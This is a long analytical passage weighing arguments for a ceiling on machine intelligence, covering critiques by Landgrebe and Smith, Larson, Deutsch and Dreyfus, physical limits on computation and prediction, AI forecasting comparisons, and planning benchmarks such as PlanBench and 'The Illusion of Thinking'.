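A well-known argument from physics supports the view that a computer could model human thought. It builds on the Church-Turing thesis, according to which an idealised computer can carry out any calculation that a person can do by following fixed rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch made a stronger claim, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He had a quantum computer in mind, because ordinary computers cannot simulate quantum systems exactly. The brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle is true, a computer with enough time and memory could do whatever a brain does.

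Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and do not claim that thought involves anything beyond physics. They object that the principle is an unproved conjecture and that physics has accurate models mainly for artificial or highly idealised settings. These objections weaken the principle as a proof that human-level machines are possible. But to show that such machines are impossible, they would also need a reason to think that brains are an exception to the principle, and these objections don't provide one.

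Their most important answer is that people cannot find out the equations and starting state needed to simulate a brain. That would mean specifying about 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with them, and no instrument can measure all this. But they add that they do not consider a complex system uncomputable once its equations and starting state are known. This concession allows that a program with human abilities could exist, so the argument no longer supports a hard ceiling below human level. The remaining claim is that no one will ever find such a program by any method.

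They also argue that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history and would be no better at predicting an open environment. But the person whose brain it was could not predict that environment perfectly either. A simulation given the same sights and sounds would respond as that person would, which is enough to match people.

They raise a similar objection to the universal approximation theorem, which critics of the book often cite. The theorem shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. It does not show that training will find that network from a finite set of examples, and it assumes that the function stays fixed. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) makes the case for universality in language models, which can in principle carry out any computable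 procedure as they generate text. The paper notes that computational complexity limits what users can get from them in practice. Universality rules out one reason why machines might fail, but it does not guarantee that anyone will find the right program.

### Does a machine have to model the brain?

The argument also assumes that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, a premise the outline above leaves unstated. Rapaport (2023) identifies this premise in the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* He distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system produces its behaviour, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Just as two programs can sort a list by different steps, an AI system could match what people do without working as they do. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark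 that people can fly although they still do not understand feathers.

Chess programs support Rapaport's point, since they beat every grandmaster without modelling a grandmaster's brain. A defender of the book can reply that chess has fixed rules, while general intelligence must deal with an open world. That distinction is fair, but it changes the argument to a claim that open-ended tasks are special, which the difficulty of modelling a brain does not establish.

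Simon argues that a machine with human-level intelligence need not copy any particular person's mind. Small errors could matter a great deal if the aim were to preserve one person's mind in a computer, but a model can behave realistically without matching a specific case. For example, a computer can generate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do, even though nobody can predict weeks ahead exactly where a particular hurricane will come ashore. Simon also points to the drum machines of the 1980s, which made music even though they could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer.

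The reply in defence of the book is that it never demanded a perfect copy, and that nobody can model even how a parrot solves a problem it has not met before. The book's definition supports the first part, since it counts a model as adequate if its errors don't matter for the intended purpose. But this weaker standard makes impossibility harder to prove, because the proof would have to show that every possible approximation is too poor to, say, plan a delivery route or diagnose an illness as well as an expert does.

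Rapaport finds no such proof. In several places the book claims only that no *known* mathematics can model complex systems, which leaves room for mathematics that nobody has invented. The book argues that this would take a revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and it cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that none will come. Rapaport contrasts this prediction with Turing's proof that no program solves the halting problem, and a proof carries much more weight than a prediction by eminent physicists.

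Engineers can also build things before they can model them. Rapaport's example is the steam engine, which people built even though the book itself lists it among systems that resist full mathematical analysis. Developers of neural networks choose a training procedure rather than write equations for thought, and they only partly understand the network it produces. Landgrebe and Smith count such a network as an implicit model and doubt that optimisation can ever find an adequate one. But natural selection produced human brains without any model, so trial and selection can lead to intelligence even if nobody understands the result. Understanding may come later, and Neuroskeptic (2026) suggests in *AI and Human Self-Understanding* that modern AI models may themselves offer a path to it.

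The sharp division between brains and computers is also questionable. Simon points out that neural networks show several of the supposed marks of complexity during training. Their internal numbers keep changing, and the process can be non-ergodic because it may settle into one solution and never reach the others. Simple programs such as Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to a few rules, can also behave in ways that nobody can predict without running them.

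### What tests of AI can show

Landgrebe and Smith made a claim that is easier to check in an earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They argued that for mathematical reasons no one could program a machine to master human dialogue "in its full generality", though machines might succeed in very restricted contexts. Chatbots now converse on almost any subject, far more than the paper expected from narrow AI. The claim can still be defended only because it specifies "full generality". Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes the continuing dispute over whether language models have passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

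Landgrebe and Smith attack the test scores that developers cite as evidence of general ability. SWE-bench Verified measured whether a model could repair real software faults. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after its staff found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems they examined, all of which a strong model had failed to solve consistently. The flaws included tests that rejected correct repairs. Some models could also reproduce reference solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a successor with private code, when it appeared, compared with more than 70 percent for similar models on the older test. SWE-bench Pro was also meant to be harder, so memorised answers explain only part of the gap.

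The two authors acknowledge that none of this proves their thesis. A faulty test does not show that a model has an ability, but that doesn't mean the ability is absent, let alone impossible. They also accept that models make measurable but smaller gains on tests that guard against memorised answers.

They make one prediction, which is that tests that keep supplying new material will show that machines cannot handle sequences of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) that were absent from training. They cite Shojaee and colleagues' *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) in support. Taken literally, the prediction has already failed, since almost any long paragraph a user types is a new sequence, and AI systems have proved open conjectures whose proofs no training data could have contained. A more plausible version is that machines cannot handle material that differs in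 *kind* from what they have seen, but to test it, someone would have to say in advance what counts as a new kind.

### Larson and the guessing of hypotheses

Another group of arguments starts from the ability to find explanations, which the philosopher Charles Peirce called abduction. Deduction works out what must follow from given statements, and induction generalises from examples. In Peirce's account of abduction, which Legg (1996) gives in a review of the book *Abductive Inference*, someone notices a surprising fact, sees that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. For example, a doctor who sees an unexplained rash might suspect a drug that the patient started last week.

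Peirce's pattern shows why a hypothesis deserves attention once someone has thought of it, but it does not explain where the hypothesis comes from. This gap is central to *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the computer scientist Erik Larson. He writes that people guess plausible hypotheses "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities" (quoted in The Next Web, 2021). Researchers tried to automate abduction in the 1980s and 1990s with abductive logic programming. A programmer supplied a list of permitted hypotheses, and the program searched for those that would imply the observed facts. Larson told TechTalks, for its article *Abductive inference*, that such systems were only a variant of deduction.

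The Independent Institute reduces the book's argument to two premises, that human-level intelligence requires abduction and that no one knows how to program it. These imply that present computers lack human-level intelligence, but they imply nothing about future ones, and Larson does not seem to think otherwise. In the terms used here, he argues for a ceiling on a method. The publisher's summary, which LibraryAware reproduces, presents the book as a warning that hype about existing methods delays the development of truly humanlike AI.

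Even that conclusion is less secure than it looked in 2021. Nobody has programmed abduction step by step, but language models generate hypotheses after training on text, just as they write grammatical sentences without a programmed grammar. The Independent Institute's review also points out that it is unclear what abduction is or how people do it. Without a clear account of the process, we can only find out whether a machine can do it by comparing the quality of its guesses with the quality of people's.

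### Deutsch and universal explainers

David Deutsch, who proposed the principle about physical simulation, agrees with Larson about what is missing but draws a very different conclusion. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) follows the philosopher Karl Popper in treating all thinking as conjecture and criticism, in which people guess at explanations and then look for errors in them. Someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and fill it with dry kindling has to guess what the groove is for. Deutsch argues that updating probabilities can help the observer choose among existing guesses but cannot supply a new one.

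He is nevertheless sure that machines can acquire this ability. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argued that the universality of computation makes human-level AI possible. He added that humans can create explanations and chimpanzees cannot, so the information behind this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA. Researchers might therefore lack only a single idea, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

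Deutsch calls anything with this ability a universal explainer, and he thinks all universal explainers have the same reach. A universal computer can carry out any computation another can, so people can think anything a machine can think. Deutsch therefore rejects the idea that future machines could surpass humans as far as humans surpass insects. He allows for differences in speed and memory, but expects technology to even them out.

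One weak point in the argument is the step from computing to understanding. A person could carry out a program's instructions with pencil and paper for a lifetime and never understand the theory the program was working out. Speed also matters more than the argument implies. At one operation a second, a person would need about 32 years to do by hand what a computer doing a billion operations a second does in one second. If people used the machine to close that gap, they would depend on it for the abilities they gained. If people and machines have equal reach, no explanation is permanently beyond people, but a machine could still find explanations sooner or outperform an expert who works without AI.

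Deutsch believes that current methods have a ceiling. A chess program cannot decide to play for an interesting position instead of a win, because its designers improved it by directing its search ever more narrowly towards winning. He concludes that developers will have to stop setting a testable goal and training a program to meet it. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises Deutsch's view in a talk as "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

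In 2025 Deutsch accepted a test that could prove him wrong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future model that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. The reason for choosing the problem matters to him because he sees thinking as mainly choosing one's own motivations.

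No AI system has clearly passed. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a candidate framework for quantising gravity among the results AI helped produce in November 2026. A candidate framework is not yet an established theory, and according to the article, human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

Some people now treat the choice of problem as the real mark of creativity. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, recalls a colleague who dismissed AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis because no AI had independently posed a question of that importance. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. That criticism does not apply to Deutsch, who made the choice of goals central to his account years before the proof. But hardly any mathematicians have met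 the standard of posing a question as important as Riemann's. A machine could also explain evidence better than every human expert while people still chose what it should explain.

### Dreyfus and bodily skill

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI in the 1960s, argued that intelligence depends on skills that nobody can put into rules. His main book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear in response to the road, without consulting the rule a learner might follow. He thought people notice what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and a familiar world. A program that stores facts and rules would need further rules to decide which are relevant, and then more rules to apply those.

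AI researchers initially made fun of Dreyfus, especially after he lost a game of chess to an MIT program, Mac Hack, in 1967. His criticism seemed stronger in the 1980s, when developers of rule-based systems struggled to give them common sense. Neural networks then changed the argument because they learn from examples rather than explicit rules. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus took neural networks seriously but doubted that they would generalise as people do without human-like bodies and needs. Language models, which have no bodies, have since been able to apply what they learned in training to a very wide range of subjects.

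Landgrebe and Smith make a claim similar to his. They argue that practical intelligence operates below consciousness, so no relevant training data could ever exist. For some physical skills, however, machines can generate the data themselves. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Elia Kaufmann and colleagues trained a drone by trial and error, largely in simulation, without anyone having to put a pilot's skill into words. The drone won most of its races against three human champions on a real track. Homes are much less predictable than a racecourse, and Stanford HAI found that robots still fail at most household tasks.

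## Physical limits on computing and on prediction

Even if developers found a program for human-level thought, it would have to run on a physical machine, which uses energy, gives off heat and takes time to move signals. Physics sets a limit on each of these. It also limits how far ahead anyone can predict, and planning depends on prediction. Nearly all of these limits apply to brains as well as machines, so their importance depends on how far above human ability they lie.

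### The least energy a computation can use

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy cost of erasing information. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy, which measures how many states it might be in, has fallen. Total entropy cannot fall, so the cell must release some heat into its surroundings. The least possible heat is

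E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this gives 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy it takes to lift an apple by a metre, could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. When the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the gate keeps no record of which. The only way around Landauer's limit is reversible computing, in which the outputs always determine the inputs and the circuits recover most of their energy instead of losing it as heat.

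Current chips are far from Landauer's limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines the Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. It performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. Each operation uses enough energy to erase some 250 million bits at Landauer's limit. Newer chips are more efficient, but the improvement is tiny compared with this gap.

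An operation has to erase more than one bit, so the true gap is smaller. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that a bare circuit for multiplying two 16-bit numbers needs about 4,800 transistors, and that perhaps a tenth of them switch each time. If each transistor that switches erases one bit, the H100 uses around 500,000 times the minimum energy. If instead all 80 billion transistors on the chip had to erase a bit in every clock cycle, the minimum power would be 0.4 watts, and the chip uses about 1,700 times that.

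Present chip technology cannot close this gap. A transistor working at Landauer's limit would be unreliable because random thermal motion could flip it, and reliable storage probably takes ten to a hundred times as much energy. Wires are a bigger problem. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, four times as much as the arithmetic in a 16-bit operation. Ho and colleagues combined estimates of the lowest achievable energy use of switches and wires, and concluded that efficiency could improve about 200-fold beyond the H100. This estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five in either direction, so the true figure could easily be 40 or 1,000. Efficiency has recently doubled every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years.

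This ceiling applies to only one method of computing, because the estimate excludes reversible logic, computing with light, analogue circuits and chips that calculate inside their memory. It would still allow much larger training runs. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, $100 million of electricity would pay for about 10³⁰ operations on chips at the estimated limit, about ten thousand times the 10²⁶ operations of the largest training runs. The chips would cost extra. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at about $30,000, compared with $3,000 for five years of electricity.

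### Chips and brains compared

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody knows how many operations per second it performs on that power, because neurons do not do arithmetic on stored numbers and researchers disagree about which processes inside them matter. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the estimates. Those based on the brain's known mechanisms mostly fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and he put the chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed at less than 10 percent.

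| System | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, 16-bit numbers | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Human brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Human brain, range for 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Limit of present chip technology, central estimate | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Landauer's limit, if an operation erases 480 bits | 7 × 10¹⁷ |

On the middle estimate, the brain is about 35 times as efficient as an H100, and the best possible chip of the present kind would be about six times as efficient as the brain. But on the low estimate, the H100 is already more efficient than the brain, and on the high estimate, the brain is about 17 times as efficient as present chip technology is ever likely to be.

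Efficiency limits how much a machine can compute with a given amount of power, but machines can use far more power than a brain. A 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains. Even if each brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, H100s running on that power would match the operations of about 1,400 brains. The energy needed per operation therefore does not keep machines below human level. Whether developers can obtain the electricity depends on supply and cost, and enough operations do not guarantee ability, since someone still has to find the right program.

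### Distance and heat

No signal can travel faster than light. Ho and colleagues calculate that light covers only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100 chip. A signal therefore needs at least 600 cycles to cross a 100-metre hall, so chips at opposite ends cannot exchange results every cycle. This delay slows computations in which each step needs the result of the last, but it matters less when a job splits into parts that can run separately.

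Brains face a much tighter version of the same limit. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes around 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine could be that wide and still send a signal from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does.

Packing components closer together shortens the distances between them but makes them harder to cool. An H100 gives off its 700 watts from about eight square centimetres of silicon, more than ten times as much heat per unit of area as a kitchen hotplate. Stacking chips makes cooling harder still, because a solid block of chips with sides twice as long produces eight times as much heat but has only four times the surface to shed it from. Engineers can run coolant through the block or spread the chips out, but both lengthen the wires. Heat therefore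 limits how dense a machine can be but doesn't directly limit its size.

### How much the hard limits leave open

Genewein and colleagues collect the hard limits on any future AI in a table with six groups:

- Fundamental physics includes Landauer's limit and the speed of light, along with two much more distant bounds. Bremermann's limit is the greatest speed at which matter can compute, and Bekenstein's bound is the most information that a region of given size and energy can hold.
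- Real time limits how fast anyone can learn from processes that no computer can simulate accurately enough, such as the growth of an organism.
- Physical manipulation takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible.
- Ignorance remains because measurements are finite and imprecise, which limits both prediction and control.
- Complexity theory and logic supply the last two groups, which are the worst-case hardness results and the theorems of Gödel and Turing.

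The known physical limits on computing are far above what the brain does. Bremermann's limit is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram of matter, which is more than 10³³ times the brain's rate, even on the 10¹⁷ estimate. Bekenstein's bound for an object with the mass and size of a brain is around 10⁴² bits.

Genewein and colleagues warn that nobody can derive from such limits whether a future AI could have particular abilities, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain. They add that theoretical limits may be "quite vacuous" in practice, as in chess, where strong play does not need a perfect search. A limit 33 orders of magnitude above the brain also cannot explain why machines would stop near human level, which weakens arguments for a low ceiling. The group thinks AI is unlikely to plateau there, at least if one counts large collectives of AI systems.

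The time that experiments take is likely to matter much sooner than the bounds from fundamental physics. Suppose a drug trial takes five years and the analysis takes one. If a machine does the analysis a thousand times faster, the whole project drops from six years to about five. The wait would slow any research that depends on such trials, including research by AI. But people have to wait for the same trials, so the delay gives them no advantage over machines.

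### Chaos and the weather

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. *Dual Computational Horizons* gives the standard formula for how far ahead anyone can predict such a system:

T = (1/λ) × ln(δ / Cε)

Here ε is the error in the first measurement, δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and C is a constant. The measurement error appears inside a logarithm, so multiplying the precision by a given factor, even a huge one, adds only a fixed amount of time to the forecast.

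Suppose errors double every two days. A forecaster measures the temperature to within 0.1 degrees and can accept an error of 3.2 degrees. The error reaches that size after five doublings, or ten days. If new instruments make the first measurement 1,024 times as precise, the error needs ten more doublings to reach 3.2 degrees, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the forecast lasts thirty days instead of ten. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another twenty days.

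In the real atmosphere, errors at the scale of a single thundercloud can double within hours, so extra precision extends the forecast by less than the formula implies. Meteorologists commonly put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at two to three weeks. No amount of intelligence removes this limit, though averages such as typical April rainfall remain predictable much further ahead.

Weather forecasts have improved greatly within this limit. The US National Hurricane Center's average error in predicting a storm's position three days ahead has fallen by more than half since 1990, as satellites, computers and models improved. The atmosphere is as chaotic as it was in 1990, so the errors that have since disappeared cannot have been due to chaos.

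The same reasoning would apply to comparing a machine with human experts. Suppose an AI model and a team of experts forecast the same storms, and the team's average error is 200 kilometres while the model's is 150. At least 50 kilometres of the team's average error was avoidable. The comparison would need many storms, because a few unusual ones can change the averages.

Chaos limits planning less than it limits prediction, because a planner can measure again and change course. A pilot in turbulence cannot predict every gust a minute ahead, but corrects for each one as it comes. Long forecasts matter most for irreversible decisions, such as where to build a dam. For other decisions, a machine that measures more often and reacts faster than a person can do better even if it cannot predict any further ahead.

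### Forecasting political events

There is no accepted theory of how quickly errors grow in political forecasts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor nevertheless argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people are already close to the limit of accuracy. They think most of the remaining error is irreducible because it comes from chance in the events. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. This prediction is part of their wider argument that people's power over the world comes more from their tools than from their intelligence.

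The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, illustrates irreducible error. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning. A forecaster who gives exactly that probability can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while one who says 60 percent can expect 0.22. Almost all of the second forecaster's error is therefore unavoidable.

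But the unavoidable part depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a forecaster could use local polls to divide such candidates into two equal groups, one with a 90 percent chance of winning and the other with a 50 percent chance. The best expected score would then fall from 0.21 to 0.17. Nobody can calculate how close people are to the limit, because nobody knows the true probabilities of elections or what better analysis might reveal. The practical test is whether anyone can consistently beat the best human forecasters.

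AI systems have quickly caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two on ForecastBench. In an earlier round, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

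This result warrants caution. The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the market questions are not novel geopolitical problems, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the examples support its point. *The Copier Line* adds that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they could see, and none demonstrably beat it. So a system could score well just by staying close to the price.

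The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct test, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answer the same questions over the same months. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus used 99 questions on subjects including politics, geopolitics and elections, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems. It combined each group's answers into a team forecast. The human team led by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the human team won the latest round by 0.26 points a question, far too little to distinguish from luck. As individuals, four professionals still beat every AI system.

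Politics makes up only part of these tests. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now judges AI systems to be close to human performance. He notes that a system from a company he works with came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, where people and machines compete together, and that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup.

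No test shows AI clearly ahead of the best human teams, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. But parity could mean either that AI and humans face the same limit or that AI is still improving and has only just caught up. Several more rounds at parity, while AI kept improving at other tasks, would favour the first explanation.

The spring results suggest that the human team had not reached the limit. It did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the AI team often won the others by larger margins, so the two teams were giving different forecasts. When two teams are equally accurate on average but disagree, the average of their forecasts scores better than either. For example, if an event happens after one team says 90 percent and the other 70 percent, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.01 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.05. A combined forecast of 80 percent scores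 0.04. The professionals could therefore probably have avoided some of their error using information already available, though the gain might be small. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for some avoidable error, saying it is unclear how to count minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

Conditional questions, such as how adopting a policy would affect crime, are more useful for planning. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on these about a year earlier, and that experts still consider it weaker than top superforecasters. A conditional forecast can also mislead a planner about cause. If a bad economy helps the opposition win an election, a poor economy afterward does not show that the winner caused it. Researchers are using the strategy game Freeciv to measure causal forecasting directly, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision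 and see what happens.

Political forecasting is the only case here in which the limit may be close to human ability, and machines forecast roughly as well as the best people. Machines would still have a practical advantage at equal accuracy. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. A planner with an equally accurate machine could compare hundreds of possible plans in that time.

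## Experiments on planning and long tasks

Forecasts that take little compute help a planner only if it can produce workable plans to compare. Researchers began testing this ability in language models in 2022, and several of their experiments became standard evidence for the claim that such models cannot plan. The experiments' value as evidence for a ceiling depends on how later models did on similar tasks.

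### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University released the test set PlanBench in 2022. Its best-known puzzles are about stacking blocks. A prompt explains the rules, such as that a hand can pick up a block only when nothing is on top of it. A program then checks the model's plan.

PlanBench also has a disguised version of these puzzles, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the logic but changes the words, so that "attack" replaces "pick up" and "overcome" replaces "stack". Someone who reasons from the rules can solve both versions, so a much lower score on the disguised one suggests reliance on remembered examples of block stacking. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, solved about a third of the ordinary puzzles and fewer than 5 percent of the disguised ones. Kambhampati concluded that language models retrieve approximate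 plans from their training data instead of working them out.

Scores on the disguised puzzles rose sharply in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers). Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones, but only about 24 percent of larger puzzles that needed 20 to 40 moves.

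Some models now score close to the maximum. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results on four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, averaged 97 percent without help. GPT-5-mini averaged 77 percent without help and 92 percent when it translated each problem into a formal language for a conventional planning program to solve.

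PlanBench's block puzzles are small, with at most five blocks and shortest solutions of at most 16 moves. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) therefore uses 360 newly generated problems of eight types from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software. The largest block puzzles have 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps. In the disguised versions, random strings replace every name. The table shows how many problems each system solved.

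| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's written reasoning often identified a familiar puzzle behind the random names, so memory may explain part of its score. But it never identified four of the eight puzzle types, and on those Gemini still solved all but 7 of the 141 problems it had solved under ordinary names.

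The language models used far more computing power than the conventional planners. Scorpion Maidu ran on a single processor core for at most 30 minutes a problem, and conventional planners often finish within seconds. Conventional planners also remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan, which this test did not require. Because conventional planners can solve these problems, even a complete failure by language models would have shown a ceiling on one method rather than on machines in general.

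### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models break down beyond a certain level of difficulty. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge one step at a time: the Tower of Hanoi, block stacking, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

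The tests covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, among others. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones every model's score fell to zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although their output limits allowed more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

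Critics objected that some of the tests were impossible to pass. The Tower of Hanoi with 13 discs takes 8,191 moves. At about ten tokens a move, writing them out takes about 82,000 tokens, but the test allowed only 64,000. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the test counted these cases as failures.

Both objections are correct, but they do not explain the earliest failures. DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight or nine discs, depending on its settings, and those puzzles take only 255 and 511 moves to solve. Models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

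Alex Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which several models wrote a program to solve the 15-disc puzzle. They nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models knew the procedure but struggled to carry it out move by move. Many textbooks print the procedure, so the test does not show whether the models could devise one for an unfamiliar puzzle.

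*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran two of the puzzles, and its results partly support each side. Models still went wrong at around eight discs when they gave the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that output length was no longer a problem. But they solved solvable versions of River Crossing with more than 100 pairs. With a larger boat, those versions are long but repetitive, so a puzzle with many pairs can be easier than one with three.

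The Apple group also answered a criticism about randomness. Language models usually choose each token partly by chance, so a long answer gives them many opportunities to choose badly. The group reran DeepSeek-R1 with this randomness switched off, and it still collapsed. In block stacking, it failed at 4 blocks without randomness and at 30 with it. Randomness is therefore not the main cause, but the point of collapse is hard to see as a fixed limit on the model when one setting changes it so much. The experiment did not test people, so nobody knows how many discs a person could manage under the same conditions.

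### How small errors compound

A long plan can fail even if every step is easy. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. The length at which this chance falls to one half is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If a model completes each step with 99 percent reliability and errors are independent, it has a 50 percent chance of finishing a plan of about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent reliability, the same chance applies to a plan of about 693 steps, and at 99.99 percent, to one of about 6,931. Each tenfold cut in the error rate therefore allows plans about ten times as long, although it raises single-step accuracy by less than one percentage point.

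The same arithmetic can produce a sudden collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. With randomness switched on, DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disc puzzle 18.2 percent of the time. A success rate of about 99.3 percent on each of the 255 moves would give that result. At the same accuracy per move, it would solve seven discs 43 percent of the time, nine discs 3 percent and ten discs 0.1 percent. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate produces a drop that looks like a hard limit. The calculation does not explain the failure on an 11-move River Crossing, where the model must have had trouble finding the right moves.

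Akshit Sinha and colleagues studied this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). To separate carrying out a plan from making one, they gave each model a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, they named some of the words and asked the model to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both made almost no mistakes on a single turn. A benchmark of short tasks could therefore suggest that progress is slowing while the length of task a model can complete is still growing fast.

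Errors in these experiments were also not independent. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their input included their earlier ones. Making the model larger did not fix this, but reasoning before each answer largely did. With reasoning, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single response.

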